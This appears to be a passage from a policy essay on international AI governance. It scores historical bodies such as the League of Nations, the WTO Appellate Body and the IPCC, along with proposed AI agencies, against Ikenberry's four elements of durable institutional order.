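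Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the Copenhagen process took at least sixteen months, which was fast for diplomacy but would be slow for AI. At a rate of sixfold a year, algorithms would improve about elevenfold in that time, so a threshold based on the evidence in the original proposal would be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

The ozone treaty also benefited from companies developing substitutes for CFCs, which made each new cut easier to accept. With AI, efficiency gains make the forbidden capability cheaper and available to more people. Each adjustment would therefore restrict more people, and opposition would probably grow.

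Shipping treaties use a different method, called tacit acceptance. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed explicit acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments were slow to submit their acceptances, and none of the amendments from 1966 onwards entered into force. Under the 1974 convention, changes to most technical rules take effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by a deadline. But a country that objects is not bound, so a similar rule for AI would let the United States or China opt out of any change it disliked.

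Some treaties rely on regular reviews instead. The NPT has one every five years, and governments settle its outcome by consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, this time mainly because of a dispute over Iran. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a procedural decision on strengthening the reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031, and over five years, sixfold annual progress would compound to a factor of 7,776.

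If states fail to agree at a review of the NPT, the treaty stays as it was, which is tolerable because the definition of a nuclear weapon hardly changes. But an AI threshold that stays the same becomes a little looser every month as the technology improves. An expiry date would be worse, since a government that wanted no limits could wait for the agreement to lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

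A better default for AI would be a threshold that fell automatically on a published schedule unless the members voted to stop it. But if the schedule was based on sixfold annual progress and the true rate was threefold, the limit would be eight times too strict after three years and stop much harmless work. The members would need a quick way to correct it, and someone would have to control that process.

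### Who gets to adjust

Negotiators know that whoever can change the details of a rule has much of the power to make it. The original Montreal Protocol required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to include parties responsible for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the large industrial economies. The London Amendment of 1990, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could impose an adjustment on the other.

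An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power would resemble the original rule. By most estimates the United States has well over half of the world's AI computing power, so it alone could block any change. China would surely reject a treaty that gave it no such veto. A weighted vote could also reward lenient countries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have a large say in shipping rules because foreign owners register so many ships there. If AI companies moved their data centres to whichever country taxed and inspected them least, that country would gain votes on how strict the rules should be.

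Lowering a training limit can also help whoever is ahead. Suppose an American company has already trained a model with 10^25 operations when the members reduce the limit to 10^24. The company keeps its model, while a Chinese competitor is no longer allowed to train an equal one. In Ikenberry's terms, the lower limit has raised the returns to power, even though it applies to everyone. The members could avoid this by applying the new limit to existing models as well, or by giving other countries access to them, but the American company would oppose both.

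Leaving adjustments to a technical board would be quicker than holding a conference, but the board would be an attractive target for capture by companies. The members could reduce that danger by limiting the board's discretion. For example, they might let it speed up or slow down the schedule by up to half, but require the consent of both the United States and China for any larger change. Neither country alone could then stop the threshold from falling. A country that strongly objected could still leave, which makes the exit clause more important under a flexible rule, so the two have to be negotiated together.

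### How entrenched the six bodies are

The US-China dialogue and incident channel is the least entrenched, since either government could stop answering at any time. China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The channel could become more durable through use. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has survived since 1963, mostly because it costs little to run and both sides have found it useful in a crisis.

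The UN scientific panel has some protection from American withdrawal, because no government can recall its members. But the General Assembly created the panel with a resolution and can reshape or abolish it with another, and a shortage of money could weaken it sooner. The panel is most likely to last if governments start relying on its annual reports. The Global Dialogue is less entrenched, since a government can stop attending without penalty.

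The network of testing institutes has no treaty, but it has outlasted the American administration that helped to found it. It is slowly becoming more entrenched in practice as members develop methods together. The network can revise a test whenever its members agree, so it adapts to new technology more easily than a treaty body would. But a government that lost interest could close its institute or cut the institute's budget.

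China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty, which gives it a firmer legal basis than these three, but it has had no time to build practical support. Common technical standards could create that support. If ministries in thirty countries bought software that followed WAICO's formats, they would have good reason to stay even if they fell out with China. It would also be harder to agree on one set of standards with the United States later, because WAICO's members would have to replace that software.

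A joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have a building and staff with long careers invested in it. CERN's history is encouraging, since Spain left in 1969 but returned in 1983, and physicists still use a tunnel that the laboratory dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine. An AI laboratory would be less entrenched, because its chips would be obsolete within several years and its members would repeatedly have to decide whether to pay for new ones. MAGIC would be much harder to get rid of, since it would hold the only advanced models. But it would be vulnerable to exit, because a departing member might take a copy of those models.

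An inspection agency could be the most entrenched of the six on paper. It would build up inspectors, chip records and monitored sites that would be expensive to replace. But it would face the richest opponents, and the two countries it most needed would lose the most from its decisions. MIRI's numerical limits would also weaken every year unless members kept lowering them. If the limits fell on a schedule and inspectors stayed in place during the notice period for withdrawal, the agency might last for some years. If the limits were fixed and members could leave on three months' notice, as under the NPT, it could still exist long after it had stopped limiting anything important.

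## How the four elements judge earlier international bodies

If the four elements are a good guide to the prospects of AI bodies, they should also fit older bodies whose fate we know. Here a body that survived counts as a success only if it also kept working when power shifted among its members, and if its strongest members complied when they had something to lose by complying.

Each body gets a score for each element, based on its founding documents and original procedures. A score of 0 means these hardly provide for the element, 1 means they partly provide for it, and 2 means they strongly provide for it.

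### The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War created the League of Nations to prevent another war. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, took effect in January 1920. The US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* prints the text with notes on what later happened under it.

The Covenant scores 2 for shared rules. Members with a serious dispute had to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the decision. If the Council could not agree on a report, members were free to act as they thought right. The Covenant therefore allowed some wars, but it was fairly clear which ones.

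The League of Nations scores 1 for limits on power. If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, all the others had to cut off trade and financial relations with it at once. But the Council could only recommend military force, most decisions needed unanimity, and the Covenant did not specify who would decide whether a breach had taken place. In 1921 the Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted an amendment requiring the Council to give an opinion on this, but it never took effect.

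Autonomy also scores 1. Members shared the League's costs and the Secretary-General chose its staff, but the Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, had to approve his choices. Entrenchment scores 2, because members had to give two years' notice before leaving and every country on the Council had to ratify an amendment. The total is 6 out of 8.

The United States, the strongest country, never joined the League. President Woodrow Wilson had been the League's main champion, and under the Covenant the American president was to call its first meetings. But the US Senate did not approve the treaty, and in 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany under which no League decision would bind it. In 1935 the Senate voted 52 to 36 in favour of joining the world court set up under the Covenant, which fell short of the two thirds needed.

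Japan's army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and 17 months after the fighting began the Assembly found against Japan. Only Japan voted against the finding, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. The other members refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, but they imposed no sanctions. Japan kept Manchuria and gave notice that it was leaving the League. Germany also gave notice in October 1933, after Hitler came to power. It legally remained a member for two more years but stopped taking part immediately.

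When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, the League's Council found it in breach of the Covenant within days, and members imposed sanctions. But they left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships, partly because Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the members lifted the sanctions in July 1936. Of the 63 countries that ever belonged to the League, 17 withdrew, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland.

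The League failed both tests. Most of all, it lacked a limit on the strongest states, starting with the United States, which was not a member. American membership might have made sanctions on Italy much more painful, but the unanimity rule would also have given a reluctant United States a veto. Britain and France were members and still would not accept the sacrifices needed to stop Italy. Members could easily ignore the Covenant, even though it was hard to amend and slow to leave.

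### The WTO's Appellate Body

When the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995, its members agreed on a new way to settle trade disputes. A panel heard each case first. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven judges heard each appeal.

Shared rules score 2, since countries write their maximum tariffs into the agreements as numbers. Limits on power also score 2. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. From 1995 a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the WTO could authorise the winner to raise tariffs in return.

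Autonomy scores 1 because, although the judges could not work for any government, they served four-year terms and needed every WTO member's consent for a second. Entrenchment scores 2 because changing the dispute rules required consensus, and a country could escape them only by leaving the WTO and giving up its trading rights. The total is 7.

The system worked for more than two decades, even against the United States. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs the next month. He said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests that the ruling and the threat of retaliation strongly influenced his decision.

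Appointing judges also required consensus, so any member could block an appointment. The Obama administration refused one judge a second term in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. As terms ended, the number of judges fell below three. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

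On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the judges' posts. The United States refused again, arguing that the judges had created obligations that members never accepted (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). It had listed 56 examples a month earlier.

An empty court can be worse than no court, because members can still appeal to it, and a panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal waits for judges who aren't there. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States made such an appeal in February 2026, after a panel ruled against some of its tax credits. Brazil may face the same obstacle. At the November meeting, it asked for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United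 States objected, which normally delays a panel only until the second request. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the empty court again. Some members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024) argue in *The Cooptation Dilemma* that a leading state needs the support of other powerful states, so it gives them a share in running its institutions, but each new partner reduces its control. The United States first negotiated trade rules mainly with Britain and Canada, and later with the European Community, Canada and Japan. Countries outside this group complained, so it let in Brazil and India, and then China. Negotiations stalled, and the United States lost more cases to these countries in the trade court it had helped to create. It then disabled the court and turned to smaller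 trade deals that it could control.

This seriously challenges the idea of lock-in, because a leader may have to open an institution to others to make it last, and then turn against it because they have gained influence in it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues accept that the rise of other economies and the backlash against trade at home also mattered, but they treat both as partly the result of letting more countries in. That makes their theory hard to refute, because most rival causes can count as part of it. They also tested it on only one case, where they expected the effect to be especially strong. But American opposition to the court began before Trump and continued under Biden, so one president's views cannot explain it.

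For years the Appellate Body passed the test of whether states comply when it is against their interests, but it failed when power shifted. It had no protection against a strong member that wanted to disable it while staying in the WTO. The consensus rule stopped any country from rewriting the dispute rules alone, but it also let one country block appointments. The United States complained that the judges were too independent. This fits Schweller's view that an institution cannot both be autonomous and bind strong states, although the Appellate Body came fairly close to doing both for more than twenty years.

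### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Two UN agencies created the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Scientists write the reports, and governments then approve the summaries by consensus, line by line. The IPCC scores 1 for shared rules, because it has agreed procedures but no rules on emissions. It scores 0 for limits on power.

Autonomy scores 1 because the scientists judge the evidence, but governments nominate them, approve the summaries and voluntarily provide most of the money. Entrenchment scores 0 because no treaty protects the panel and a government can stop paying at any time. The total for the four elements is 2.

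The IPCC has nevertheless completed six full assessments since 1990, which have given governments a common account of the science. In 2021 its member governments, including Saudi Arabia, approved a statement that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. The statement was unwelcome for an oil exporter, but it did not oblige Saudi Arabia to cut oil production.

Companies and governments have tried to influence the panel. In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil asked the White House whether the United States could have the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. The next year the United States backed another candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, who won. But the panel's next assessment, in 2007, attributed recent warming to humans with more confidence than the previous one, so replacing the chair did not weaken the panel's main conclusion.

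The current dispute, over when to publish the next three reports, is more damaging. Governments have failed six times in a row to agree on a schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three reports in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for a later schedule. China also argued for 2029, saying that scholars in developing countries need more time to contribute, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026).

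At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables for the final report. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them, and the latest completion date is only ten months after the earliest. Governments are probably fighting over those months because the stocktake could affect their national targets. They can accept a report that nobody has to act on, but they are much more careful with one that will soon be useful in a negotiation. The UN's AI panel should be able to avoid this dispute, because its founding resolution already requires a report every year.

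The American withdrawal in January 2026 also put the panel's budget under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed talks on the timetable until March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group working on the first report, called the panel's cheerful announcement "misleading" and said that work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

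The IPCC has therefore kept working through large shifts in power, though it is now in some trouble. The test of costly compliance hardly applies, because the IPCC asks governments for little besides money and agreement to a text.

### Five bodies compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) scores only 1 for limits because nuclear safeguards exempt the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers. It also scores 1 for entrenchment because a country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. The Montreal Protocol scores 2 for limits because its adjustments bind even the countries that vote against them.

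| Body | Shared rules | Limits on power | Autonomy | Entrenchment | Kept working when power shifted? | Did the strongest comply at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| WTO Appellate Body | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No | Often, until 2019 |
| IPCC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes, with difficulty | Hardly tested |
| IAEA | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Mostly | Hardly tested, since the nuclear powers are largely exempt |
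| Montreal Protocol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes, though the cost fell |

Bodies with high scores did not reliably succeed. The Appellate Body and the Montreal Protocol have identical scores, but only the Protocol succeeded. The difference is most likely due to how the burden of complying changed over time, which the four elements do not cover. Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone cuts easier to accept, while trade rulings became harder for the United States to accept as China and other rising economies won more cases. An AI agreement would probably resemble the Appellate Body in this respect, because a limit on training becomes harder to keep as the forbidden models become more valuable.

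The IPCC had the lowest score and still succeeded, but its task was modest. None of the five bodies succeeded at a demanding task with a low score, so the elements may still be necessary for bodies that demand a lot from strong states, even if they are not sufficient.

Adding up the scores also gives all four elements equal weight, though limits on power matter most to Ikenberry. The League gets as many points for its two-year notice period as the Appellate Body gets for rulings that the loser could not block.

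### How much five cases can show

These five bodies are well known and differ in useful ways, but they are not a fair sample. With so few, judging one body differently can change the pattern. Someone who considers the Appellate Body a success because it produced useful rulings for more than twenty years would find that three of the four high-scoring bodies did fairly well, and might conclude that the list works.

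Hindsight can also bias the scores. The Covenant's rule against resorting to war seems clear as written, but Japan never declared war on China and called its conquest of Manchuria an "incident". A reader who knows this may want to lower the League's score for shared rules to 1. The Appellate Body's appointment rule now looks like an obvious weakness, but the same agreement required members to fill vacancies as they arose, and few people in 1995 expected a member to refuse for years. The six AI bodies allow a fairer test because people can record their scores before anyone knows what will happen.

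The most serious difficulty is that power may explain both how states design a body and what happens to it. The United States may have accepted binding trade rulings in 1995 because it expected to win most of its cases, and abandoned them when it began to lose more often. Governments may have given the IPCC no authority so that it could never do much harm to their interests. If so, the four elements would only reflect what strong states wanted at the time. Ikenberry calls the choice between power and institutions a "false dichotomy". In his view, differences in power create the problem that states face after a war but do not determine how they solve it.

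A better way to separate the effect of rules from the effect of power is to compare one dispute under different rules. In 1993 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against Europe's restrictions on imported bananas, and the European Community blocked both rulings. It could no longer do so under the WTO's rules, which took effect in 1995. The WTO ruled against the restrictions in 1997, and in 1999 it authorised the United States to retaliate against $191 million of European trade a year. The European Union agreed to change its system in 2001. The balance of economic power had barely changed since 1993, so the new rules probably made a difference. But Latin American countries had brought the GATT cases by themselves, and the United States joined them for the WTO case, so American power may also have helped.

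## Whether a list made for orders can judge a single agency

The scores for the League of Nations, the Appellate Body and the other older bodies came from each body's own founding documents and procedures. Ikenberry, however, was explaining how whole groups of states live together after a major war. An agency with a few hundred staff is a small part of such an order, so the four elements may not apply to it. Critics could also object that the list ignores whether a body does any good, treats connected elements as separate, and comes from a Western theory.

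### An agency and the order around it

*Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (Ikenberry 2018) describes international order as an "aggregation" of many rules and institutions, so no single institution has to perform every function of the order. These rules and institutions include the basic norms of sovereignty, the United Nations, and many agreements on trade, arms control, the environment and other subjects. In his summary of *After Victory*, Ikenberry likewise writes that a "web of multilateral institutions" and the openness of American politics allowed the United States to practise strategic restraint.

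An agency can therefore draw some of its power from the institutions around it. Suppose two countries pass identical food inspection laws. In one, the courts uphold closure orders and the police enforce them. In the other, the owner of a closed slaughterhouse phones a minister and reopens the next morning. Anyone scoring the two inspectorates from the text of the law would give them the same marks.

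Something similar happened to the IAEA. Its Board had the same power to refer Iran to the Security Council in 2026 as in 2006, but Russia and China were willing to let sanctions pass only in 2006.

*Constitutional Elements* (Milewicz, 2020) finds international constitutional rules mainly in binding treaties that seek universal participation, have global scope and deal with important matters. The UN Charter clearly meets that standard, but a new AI agency with a few members would not. Such an agency would also have little to borrow from in its own field. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution, and the six AI bodies still fit that description.

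An assessor can answer this objection by scoring an agency together with whatever it relies on, identifying who supplies each element and how reliable that supplier is. For example, the IAEA relies on the Security Council to order a halt, so its score for limits on power should fall when the Council is divided. This takes more judgement than reading a charter, and two assessors may well disagree about how divided the Council is.

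Ikenberry's central test can also apply to a single field if the field matters enough. A body that set postal rates could have all four elements without limiting anything a great power cared about. But if advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage, an agency that limited AI would restrain more of that country's power than most treaties do. If AI turns out to be that important, the list suits a strong AI agency better than it suits most international bodies.

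### Constitutional bodies that do harm

Ikenberry finds the first traces of constitutional order in the settlement of 1815. At the Congress of Troppau in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed the right to put down revolutions in other states. Britain objected but did not stop them, and in 1821 Austrian troops overthrew a new constitutional government in Naples. The great powers were restraining one another fairly well at the time, but some of them used the arrangement against people who wanted constitutions in their own countries.

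The four elements concern how firmly rules hold, not what they require, so they would not reveal a harmful rule. An AI treaty could ban the publication of useful safety research, and the ban could still be clear, binding, independently enforced and almost impossible to amend.

Other scholars deliberately keep the two questions apart. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, point out that a non-binding declaration and a binding treaty can have the same content. Tallberg and colleagues separate describing AI governance from judging it by standards such as democracy and justice.

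A body can also be dangerous because of the power it holds. Ikenberry put Juvenal's question "But who watches the watchers?" at the front of *Liberal Leviathan*, but his four elements mostly concern limits on member states. Lang and Wiener's *Introduction to the Handbook on Global Constitutionalism* lists four principles that address this danger better: the rule of law, a balance or separation of powers, rights, and constituent power, which is a community's authority to make its own constitution. Separation of powers is the principle behind giving MAGIC, the proposed monopoly laboratory, a separate inspectorate.

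Ikenberry's idea of returns to power can fill part of this gap if an assessor applies it to the body as well as to its members, asking what a government or the body's own director could gain by taking control of the body. MAGIC would need much stronger internal limits than the UN scientific panel, because someone who took over the panel might get a slanted report, while someone who took over MAGIC might get the most capable AI in the world.

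The four elements can show whether a rule is likely to hold, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worth having.

### Autonomy against consent

A checklist encourages designers to raise each score in turn, but raising one can lower another. The clearest conflict is that giving a body more autonomy can make its members less willing to consent to it, and it needs their consent before it can limit anyone.

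The International Criminal Court has a good deal of autonomy. When governments negotiated its charter in Rome in 1998, the United States wanted "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of every crime. Abbott and colleagues explain this as an attempt to avoid giving the court broad authority. The final charter lets the prosecutor open an investigation without a request from any government, if the judges agree. The United States and China voted against the charter, and neither has joined the court.

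The UN Security Council has the opposite design. Its founders won the consent of the strongest states by giving them a veto. This gave up most of the Council's power to restrain those states, but no permanent member has ever left.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal observed in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states rarely let international institutions become significant autonomous actors. They argue that an institution's rules have to be "incentive compatible", meaning that members follow them because doing so serves their long-term interests. If an independent AI agency regularly ruled against the United States, it would have to give the United States another reason to stay.

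The conflict is less severe when the rules are precise. Abbott and colleagues note that governments' willingness to delegate often depends on whether they expect the rules to constrain whoever receives the authority. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a law article, adds that precision can be a sign of high legalization but low delegation. A precise rule leaves less to decide. The United States and China would risk less by giving full independence to inspectors who only checked whether a training run had passed 10^24 operations than to inspectors who could stop any training they considered dangerous.

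Designers can also divide an agency's work so that its own staff establish the facts without interference, while member governments control penalties. This arrangement trades some power to punish for believable findings.

Adding the four scores hides these connections. Multiplying them would at least stop strong entrenchment from making up for having no limits. The IPCC's score would drop to zero, and the League's would be half the Appellate Body's. But the Appellate Body and the Montreal Protocol would still tie at 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8, although only one succeeded.

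Scoring each element separately still helps to find weaknesses, even though the elements affect one another. But fixing a weakness in one element can weaken another, so anyone who proposes to make an AI agency more independent should also estimate which governments would then refuse to join.

### Whether China would accept the list

Ikenberry's theory is openly liberal. In *Liberal Leviathan*, he writes that liberal democracies in particular are drawn to order based on consent, and he links such order to the rise of the Western democracies over two centuries. Lang and Wiener also take their constitutional ideas from a broadly Western tradition, and they ask whether people elsewhere share them.

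They also ask whether a rebuilt liberal order would bind the United States and Europe or encourage them to intervene in other countries. A Chinese official could reasonably ask the same about an AI agency that Americans had designed. The German Marshall Fund's *What is the Liberal International Order?* would hardly reassure the official, since it argues that Western policymakers are often so vague about what the liberal order means that they end up defending it uncritically.

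However, none of the four elements requires elections or a free press. Shared rules and limits on the strong should appeal most to countries that fear domination, whatever their form of government. In 1954 China and India agreed on five principles for their relations, including respect for sovereignty, non-aggression and non-interference. These shared rules limit what a strong state may do to a weak one, and neither government needed a liberal theory to accept them.

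Ikenberry argues that rising states want rules partly because rules protect their gains. The WTO, for example, gave them a way to challenge trade discrimination. In January 2017 Xi Jinping defended the open trading system at Davos while Donald Trump was threatening to pull back from trade agreements. Ikenberry quotes Henry Kissinger's view that the sovereign state system spread worldwide because its provisions were "procedural, not substantive", so a country could join and keep its own politics.

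Autonomy is harder for China to accept. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. But the United States did much the same in 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled against it for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Strong states, both liberal and illiberal, resist independent judges, so the difficulty probably has more to do with power than with liberalism.

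Ikenberry's reply is weaker for AI than for trade. China grew rich by selling to open markets, which gave it a reason to value the rules that kept them open, but in AI, American export controls keep the best chips from China. Ikenberry also says rising states want a larger share of authority in international institutions, including more votes and leading positions. The four elements don't cover this, so a body could score well on all of them and still give India or Nigeria almost no say.

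### What the list leaves out

How wide a body's membership should be depends partly on what the body does. Koremenos and colleagues note that countries left out of an agreement may evade or undermine it. If the United States and China limited AI training but a third country did not, companies could move their data centres there. But Koremenos and colleagues also expect membership to be more restricted where members have more to gain by cheating, because cheating is harder to control in a large group. A body that enforces limits might therefore start with a few countries, while a body that shares research can more easily admit everyone.

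The list also omits technical competence. An inspection agency could have clear rules, power over every member, independent funding and a treaty that is hard to leave, and still employ inspectors who could not tell a prohibited training run from ordinary customer traffic. Such inspectors would also be easier for companies to capture.

The list also omits *speed*. President Bush kept his steel tariffs for 21 months before lifting them under pressure from the WTO ruling. The Appellate Body deserves its high score for limits on power because it eventually restrained the strongest member. But an AI agency that took 21 months to stop a dangerous training run would be useless, even if its decision were binding.

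The list's most important omission is whether the body reduces risk. A perfectly enforced limit on pretraining could still backfire, as Kaplan fears, by pushing companies towards riskier training methods. But there is a good reason to leave results out. Abbott and colleagues exclude compliance from their definition of legalization because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. Similarly, if a low risk of disaster were one of the four elements, nobody could use the list to find out whether the other three help to prevent disasters.

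### Legalization

Abbott and colleagues use three dimensions to measure how far an international arrangement resembles law. Each dimension can be high, low or in between.

*Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. The 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable at any time and wherever they may be, which is a very strong obligation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, explicitly created no legal duties.

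*Precision* is how clearly a rule defines what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". A more precise rule is not always stricter. Drivers who normally go at 50 might slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

*Delegation* is the authority states give third parties to interpret or apply rules, settle disputes, or make further rules. An international court with binding jurisdiction has a lot of it, and a forum where governments negotiate has very little.

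Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The 1963 test ban treaty is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. Precision is close to what makes a rule shared between rivals, and delegation overlaps with both autonomy and limits on power. Ikenberry's entrenchment has no exact equivalent among the three, since a binding and precise treaty may still let its members leave on short notice. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more legalization is always better.

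### Rational design

Koremenos and colleagues start from the assumption that states design institutions to solve particular problems. They compare institutions on five features:

- *Membership* is who may join. The G7 admits only a few rich countries, while the UN is open to nearly all.
- *Scope* is the range of issues covered. A 1965 agreement between the United States and Canada dealt only with trade in cars, whereas the WTO covers most trade.
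- *Centralization* is whether one body performs important tasks for everyone, such as collecting information or enforcing rules.
- *Control* is how members make collective decisions, including how many votes each has and whether any can veto.
- *Flexibility* is how the arrangement copes with new circumstances. Escape clauses help members through a temporary shock, while renegotiation can change the institution itself.

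A design is sensible if it suits the problem, so none of the five is good or bad in itself. One of the main problems is uncertainty. Governments may be unsure about the state of the world, such as how dangerous a technology is, about behaviour, such as whether a rival is secretly breaking a rule, or about what the rival really wants. A body that helps with one kind of uncertainty may do nothing about the others.

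### The UN panel by all three lists

The UN's scientific panel on AI looks quite different depending on which list is used to judge it. The four elements are again scored from 0 to 2.

| List | Item | The UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Four elements | Shared rules | 1. Clear procedures, but no rules on frontier AI |
| | Limits on power | 0. It can only report |
| | Autonomy | 1. Independent experts, but no right to information |
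| | Entrenchment | 0. The General Assembly can abolish it by resolution |
| Legalization | Obligation | Low. Governments have no duty to act on its reports |
| | Precision | Low on AI itself, though its own procedures are precise |
| | Delegation | Low to moderate. It assesses evidence but cannot interpret rules or settle disputes |
| Rational design | Membership | Forty individual experts, appointed by a body open to all UN members |
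| | Scope | Non-military AI only |
| | Centralization | One panel assesses the science for everyone |
| | Control | One vote per country on appointments, with no veto |
| | Flexibility | High. A new resolution can change its mandate |

The panel is weak on the four elements, scoring 2 out of 8, the same as the IPCC, mainly because it does nothing to restrain the United States or China. It is also barely legalized. In Abbott and colleagues' classification, it would be closest to the G7 or, at best, the UN's specialised agencies.

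The panel does much better when judged by rational design. Its job is to reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, and governments can benefit from a shared assessment of the evidence without giving up any freedom of action. Collecting information is also the least intrusive task that states can centralize. A broad, flexible body with no power to give orders is therefore a reasonable design.

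The design suits published research better than unreleased models, because the panel cannot demand information about those models. If the United States wanted to know whether China was hiding a training run, it would be uncertain about China's behaviour, which the panel has no inspectors to check.

The lists conflict most over the General Assembly's power to rewrite the panel's mandate with an ordinary resolution. This power counts against the panel on entrenchment, because a hostile majority could weaken the panel, but in its favour on flexibility, because the UN could quickly tell it to study a new kind of system. Flexibility probably matters more for a body that only reports, but entrenchment would probably matter more for an agency that inspected data centres, since the countries it restrained would have a strong reason to rewrite its mandate.

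Voting produces a similar disagreement. The General Assembly appointed the experts over American objections, which is good for autonomy because the strongest state could not control who sat on the panel. But a designer might worry that a country with so much of the relevant information could cooperate less because it has only one vote. The IMF and the World Bank handle such differences by giving more votes to larger economies.

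A low level of legalization need not be permanent. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which was binding but mostly general, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. If governments ever negotiated a limit on frontier AI, the UN panel's reports could supply the definitions. The panel would then help restrain powerful states without gaining any new powers, and its score on the four elements would still be 2.
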